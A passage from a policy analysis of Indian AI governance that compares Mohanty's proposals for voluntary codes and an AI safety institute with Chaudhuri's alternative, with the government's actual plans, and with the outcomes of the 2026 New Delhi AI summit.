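| Purpose of voluntary rules | 2025: more than a precursor to binding rules | A first step, after which some may become mandatory | Differs from 2025, closer to 2024 |
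| Standby powers | 2024: power to order tests, audits or human control after market failure | No equivalent | Difference |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 2025: binding rules likely | No specific proposal | Difference |

The similarities do not show that Mohanty persuaded the committee. The committee cited both papers, and Ravindran had commented on a draft of the second, but the January 2025 report had recommended voluntary commitments before Mohanty's self-regulation paper came out that April. Several people had been developing similar ideas together, including Ravindran, Ghosh and Sharma, who had also worked on the January report.

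The committee's version of self-regulation gives companies less reason to comply. Its examples of incentives do not include public contracts or IndiaAI grants, though Mohanty considered financial incentives the most important kind. Sandboxes and toolkits may attract startups, but a large foreign developer can manage without them.

The committee also allowed companies to send sensitive transparency reports to regulators in confidence. This addresses the industry's worry about trade secrets, but outsiders cannot use those reports to check whether companies keep their promises.

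But the committee was more open about the possibility of compulsion, writing that legal enforcement might be necessary after the voluntary stage and that MeitY might publish a compliance schedule within nine to twelve months. Leaving out the standby powers made the move to legal enforcement harder, since the government would have to amend a law or use existing rule-making powers each time it wanted to make a promise binding.

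### Is the government now moving towards an AI law?

MeitY turned to binding rules for synthetic media in February 2026, and by the summer officials were talking about a separate AI law. In June, Vaishnaw told the news agency PTI that the government might need a new legal framework because the IT Act long predates the rapid rise of AI, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

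On 3 July S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, went further, saying that existing law had dealt adequately with the first concerns about AI but that "we may need to make a new law." Kumar (2026) reports in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* that Krishnan gave no date for one. Krishnan had written the foreword to the 2025 Guidelines only eight months earlier.

The committee had rejected a separate law only "at this stage", which left room for one later. But it had planned new laws for the long term, after the gap analysis and the amendments to existing law, and officials were discussing one much sooner than that order suggests.

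Krishnan's reason was that the technology was changing and new threats were emerging. He did not say that companies had broken their voluntary commitments, so his change of position is poor evidence that self-regulation had failed. It does show that the government was no longer willing to rely on self-regulation alone. Mohanty described a different sequence, in which binding rules would follow if voluntary ones proved ineffective or there was evidence of market failure.

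On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, as a basis for future regulation. The New Indian Express reported that it would focus on safety and cover skills, deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological disorders and other harms to users. He also said that law alone could not regulate AI and that industry had to take "the primary responsibility". Voluntary codes could therefore survive alongside a new law, as Mohanty had said.

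By 23 October the minister was saying that the risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for legislation, and that the paper would appear in the "coming weeks", according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). If the government proposes a law, Mohanty will be in a different position than in 2025, because his employer, Anthropic, develops the kind of advanced models that the law might cover.

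The consultation paper did not come out that month. On 6 December the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). This is an awkward reason to postpone a consultation on AI safety, because the models will keep changing while the government waits.

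## What should an Indian AI safety institute do, at home and abroad?

MeitY can hardly write good rules for AI models, or judge companies' promises about them, without people who know how to test them. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes for this purpose. These bodies, usually state-backed, test models, research their risks and advise government. Mohanty and Tejas Bharadwaj, a colleague at Carnegie India, argued for an Indian institute in a June 2024 essay.

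### The case for an institute

Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, trace the idea of these institutes to the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit was about "frontier models", the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Until then, companies had usually just briefed officials on the models' risks. At Bletchley they agreed to independent testing, and Britain set up an institute to develop its own ability to test models. The United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the EU soon followed.

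At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to link their institutes in an international network. Members would share testing resources, exchange findings and monitor particular harms together. India was not one of the ten, but it signed a broader ministerial statement at the summit.

The institutes had different hosts and powers. The American one was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards. Singapore made an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University its institute. The EU's AI Office had legal powers under the AI Act. The British institute had no regulatory powers but had already tested five models.

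Mohanty and Bharadwaj gave three main reasons for India to have an AI safety institute. It would provide expertise that the government lacked and a home for the safety tools Indian researchers were already developing. It could reduce pressure for burdensome regulation and make it easier for companies to meet different countries' requirements, so Mohanty and Bharadwaj expected the private sector to support it. It would also keep India involved in international talks on AI safety.

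The first reason is the strongest, because the government needs technical staff whether it chooses voluntary codes or a new law. The second could work in either direction. Good test results might reassure officials, but if the institute found that a popular recruitment tool marked down lower-caste applicants, that would strengthen the case for binding rules. Companies that backed the institute in the hope of lighter rules might then press it to keep quiet.

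The third reason is weaker than it looks, since India had taken part in both summits without an institute. It makes more sense for the network's technical work, where countries compare test results and a diplomat would have none to contribute.

### From testing models to looking for harm

In their November 2024 paper, Mohanty and Sahu proposed that the institute do basic research, safety testing, and training, and work with other countries. They also wanted it to help the government assess risks and find gaps in existing law, but leave enforcement to others.

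The government had already announced an institute when Mohanty published his self-regulation paper in April 2025, and his suggestions became more specific. He wanted the institute to support voluntary codes by setting benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems), comparing companies' transparency reports and advising companies on how to comply. He also suggested that it study how AI systems affect vulnerable communities after release, gather evidence of harm in India and improve public understanding of AI. He thought it should start with research, testing and standards, and leave rule-making and enforcement aside.

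A test before release might show that the startup's AI tool for finding tuberculosis in chest X-rays works well on a standard set of images. Under Mohanty's 2025 design, the institute could return six months after hospitals began using the tool and check whether it was missing more cases among miners with scarred lungs, or at rural clinics with old X-ray machines.

This is a sensible priority for a country that mostly uses models developed elsewhere. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the company AiEnsured, a specialist in AI testing, similarly said that foreign models carried risks of bias in India, and that tests should cover language, regional accents, gender, caste, religion and income. But he also wanted a regulator that could demand tests, investigate incidents and delay the release of unsafe systems.

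Mohanty's institute would have none of those powers at first, which would make harm harder to study. To find the missed tuberculosis cases, it would need patient records from the hospitals and probably data from the startup. Careless hospitals could refuse to share their records while careful ones agreed, so the institute would find it easiest to study the hospitals where the tool was doing the least damage.

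That matters more in Mohanty's approach than in most others, because he wants the government to decide whether to regulate based on evidence of harm. The standby powers he and Sahu proposed could force companies to submit to audits, but only once there was evidence of market failure, which the institute might need an audit to find. A narrow power to demand information would help without turning the institute into a full regulator.

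Studying harm after release is also of little use against the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats for which Mohanty expects binding rules. To learn whether a model could help someone make a weapon, testers need to examine it before its release. His design includes testing, which could happen before release, but he does not explain how India would get early access to foreign models.

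### Chaudhuri's alternative

In *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Rudra Chaudhuri, then the director of Carnegie India, urged India to reject the existing models and instead set up a centre for developing AI, which it need not call an institute.

The institute could be based at a leading technology university or at an incubator for projects with a social purpose. Technologists from Kenya and Nauru would work there alongside Germans and Americans on uses of AI in farming, water and health. They would have cheap computing power, and could adapt open-source language models with data from India and similar countries. Ministries would handle regulation.

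Chaudhuri had found Indian opinion divided. Some thought an institute could connect richer and poorer countries and give the government technical skills. Others, in both industry and government, feared another layer of bureaucracy and asked whether India was considering an institute only because the West wanted it to. Three months earlier, Mohanty and Bharadwaj had been too confident that the private sector would be in favour.

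Chaudhuri attributed much of the scepticism to the view that existing institutes were "essentially rule-making bodies", though the British one had no power to make rules. Mohanty also wanted to keep rule-making out of the Indian institute, at least at first, so the two men disagreed mainly about what work its staff would do. If a Kenyan team arrived with an app that identifies crop diseases, Chaudhuri would have the staff help to build it, while Mohanty would have them check whether it told farmers to use the wrong pesticide.

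Chaudhuri's centre would probably attract more foreign partners, because they are more likely to want cheap computing than a test report. He said the centre would also meet the safety needs that countries had identified at Bletchley, but he did not say who would test the models or what would happen if one failed. Staff who had spent a year developing the crop app would be the wrong people to judge it.

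### What did India build?

Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the institute would use a hub-and-spoke model, in which universities, research bodies and companies join a central hub and take on projects. The IndiaAI Mission would incubate the institute and had already chosen eight projects. A second call for proposals covered watermarks and labels, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress-testing tools and deepfake detection.

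The table compares this plan with the two proposals. The column on Mohanty's design combines his 2024 and 2025 papers, including co-authored ones.

| Question | Mohanty's design | Chaudhuri's proposal | The government's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is its main work? | Research, testing, benchmarks and evidence of harm | Developing useful AI, with attention to safety | Safety research based on Indian data |
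| Where is it? | A national body, with no host named | A university or incubator with outside links | A hub within the IndiaAI Mission, linked to outside institutions |
| Who takes part? | Government, companies and foreign institutes | Technologists from India and abroad | Indian universities, startups, companies and government bodies |
| Does it make rules? | Not at first | No | Not mentioned |

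The government's plan was closer to Mohanty's in subject matter, although its network of partners resembled Chaudhuri's. But the plan was mainly meant to fund research projects. A university team can build a useful deepfake detector without testing a company's model for the government.

Later accounts of the institute are hard to reconcile. An Atlantic Council article written before the New Delhi summit of February 2026 described it as a virtual body with 13 projects. In March, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) said it was already at work, but in September Business Standard reported that the government had established it.

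Others wrote that autumn as though India still had no AI safety institute. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) called the country's guidelines thoughtful but said it still needed an "operational layer of experts" to measure, monitor and inspect AI independently. Ravindran had chaired the committee behind the 2025 Guidelines. On 1 October, the Hindustan Times published an opinion article headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026).

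A likely explanation came six days later, when Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, said that 13 projects were in place and that the mission would add more after the "formal constitution" of the institute, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). The government had apparently been using the institute's name for a set of research projects before the organisation formally existed. A group of grants does not fit Hindustan Times' description of safety institutes as organisations that test models for risk and develop the science of measuring it.

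The number of projects had not changed since the Atlantic Council's article. The government named no director and gave no budget or staff numbers in its announcement, and Shrivastava's reported remarks did not include these details either. The 13 projects belong to the mission's programme for "safe and trusted" AI, so any government spending on them is not a budget for a permanent testing staff.

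There is also little published work on the point that matters most to Mohanty. Mayank Vatsa, an AI researcher at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, said in October 2026 that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". He may have been using a strict definition, since Indian researchers could have made tests for bias or language ability without calling them safety benchmarks. But he was speaking alongside Shrivastava, the official responsible for the programme, more than 20 months after the announcement, and Business Standard did not report Shrivastava naming any benchmark in reply.

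The institute's access to models is also unclear. In July 2026 a senior official said India was in talks with the United States about Project Glasswing, a programme run by Anthropic, Mohanty's employer. The purpose, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), is to test the security of India's critical digital infrastructure. This would help India find weaknesses in its own systems, but it would not necessarily let the institute examine the model for dangerous abilities, which the British institute was set up to do. The talks also suggest that India needs the cooperation of the US government as well as Anthropic.

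Even a fully staffed institute would struggle to be independent if it stayed inside the IndiaAI Mission. Mohanty and Sahu had proposed it as a source of "independent expertise". The mission is part of MeitY, and Vaishnaw announced the institute at the same event where he invited proposals to build Indian foundation models. If one of those models performed badly in a safety test, the institute would have to report the failure of a project its own parent had funded.

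### What role did Mohanty want for India abroad?

Before Mohanty proposed an institute, the essay *India's AI Strategy* (Mohanty and Sahu, February 2024) argued that India's approach could be especially valuable to developing countries. India had already used digital public infrastructure (shared systems for services such as payments) to bring more people into the financial system. Mohanty and Sahu thought India's light-touch approach to AI would appeal to governments that did not want the rich world's "obsession with 'existential risk'" to slow their development.

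They said India had to balance innovation against risk, and set out choices about three resources:

- **Data:** India's privacy law does not cover personal data that is already public, which may help companies train AI models. But India lacks well-organised data in its own languages, so models represent many of its people badly.
- **Computing power:** India wanted more of it but faced expensive chips, a shortage of skilled workers and a market that a few companies dominated. They advised the government to measure what it had and what it needed before deciding which chips to support.
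- **Models:** Small open-source models might suit many Indian uses, while some experts preferred closed systems for military work. Mohanty and Sahu expected India to use both.

Balancing better models against privacy is hard. A developer could improve a model's Marathi by training it on public posts by Marathi speakers, but they might not want a company to use their posts. Mohanty and Sahu point out gaps in both the data and the privacy law, but they do not say how much privacy India should give up for better models.

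They also criticized India's own record, saying it had no coherent strategy for regulating AI and had responded to deepfakes with ad hoc advisories and legal threats. They wanted the government to look at AI governance "through the prism of risk and safety". Other countries would have had little reason to copy India's approach until India had a coherent strategy.

### Did the New Delhi summit give India that role?

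India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, after meetings at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. It was the first in the series held in the Global South. Mondaq's *Tech Ticker Edition 75* (2026) reports delegations from more than 100 countries. Chaudhuri counted 29 jurisdictions at Bletchley, including India and the EU. Mohanty does not seem to have published an assessment of the summit.

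Those who saw it as a success emphasised who took part and what they discussed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described a shift from the existential risks of frontier AI to its real-world effects, with working groups on subjects such as jobs, inclusion, science and trusted AI. ISAS (2026), a South Asia research institute in Singapore, credited India with bringing together richer and poorer countries and drawing attention to training, technology transfer and fair participation.

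Others saw the summit as a retreat from safety. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) said it had signalled a shift in the organising idea from safety to adoption and development. The OWP's *India's AI Impact Summit and the Failure to Adequately Address AI Safety* complained that political and business leaders had talked more about innovation than regulation, though the article mistakenly names North Korea as an earlier host. On a podcast, Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India rejected the claim that the summit had left frontier risks behind, and pointed to its work on safe and trusted AI. Carnegie India has ties to the government, as it runs a technology conference with India's foreign ministry.

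The two readings partly depend on what people mean by safety. According to ISAS, the summit encouraged companies to be transparent, invest in safety research and take part in multilingual evaluations. Such an evaluation could catch a model that refuses in English to explain how to make a poison but answers the same question in Marathi. That failure would worry the people who met at Bletchley as much as anyone in New Delhi. Mohanty wanted an Indian institute to do this kind of testing.

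Still, the critics have a point about commitment, because the summit encouraged these measures but did not require them. Brookings took the American endorsement of the summit's declaration as a sign that the United States might support voluntary cooperation on AI while opposing formal global governance. A declaration it could sign on those terms was unlikely to put much pressure on American AI companies.

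The summit achieved part of what Mohanty wanted for India. India stayed in the international talks and gave developing countries a larger place in them. It did so before its safety institute formally existed, which is further evidence that a country does not need an institute to take part. The Atlantic Council noted before the summit that the institute was missing from the agenda, so India passed up an obvious chance to show other governments what it could contribute to testing.

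India's influence over the rules for the most powerful models is much less certain. In late September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to open a channel for AI safety incidents and to hold further talks on the technology. In October, eight months after India hosted the summit, Shrivastava responded that the two countries should not settle safety rules by themselves, and that India and others should be part of the consultation.
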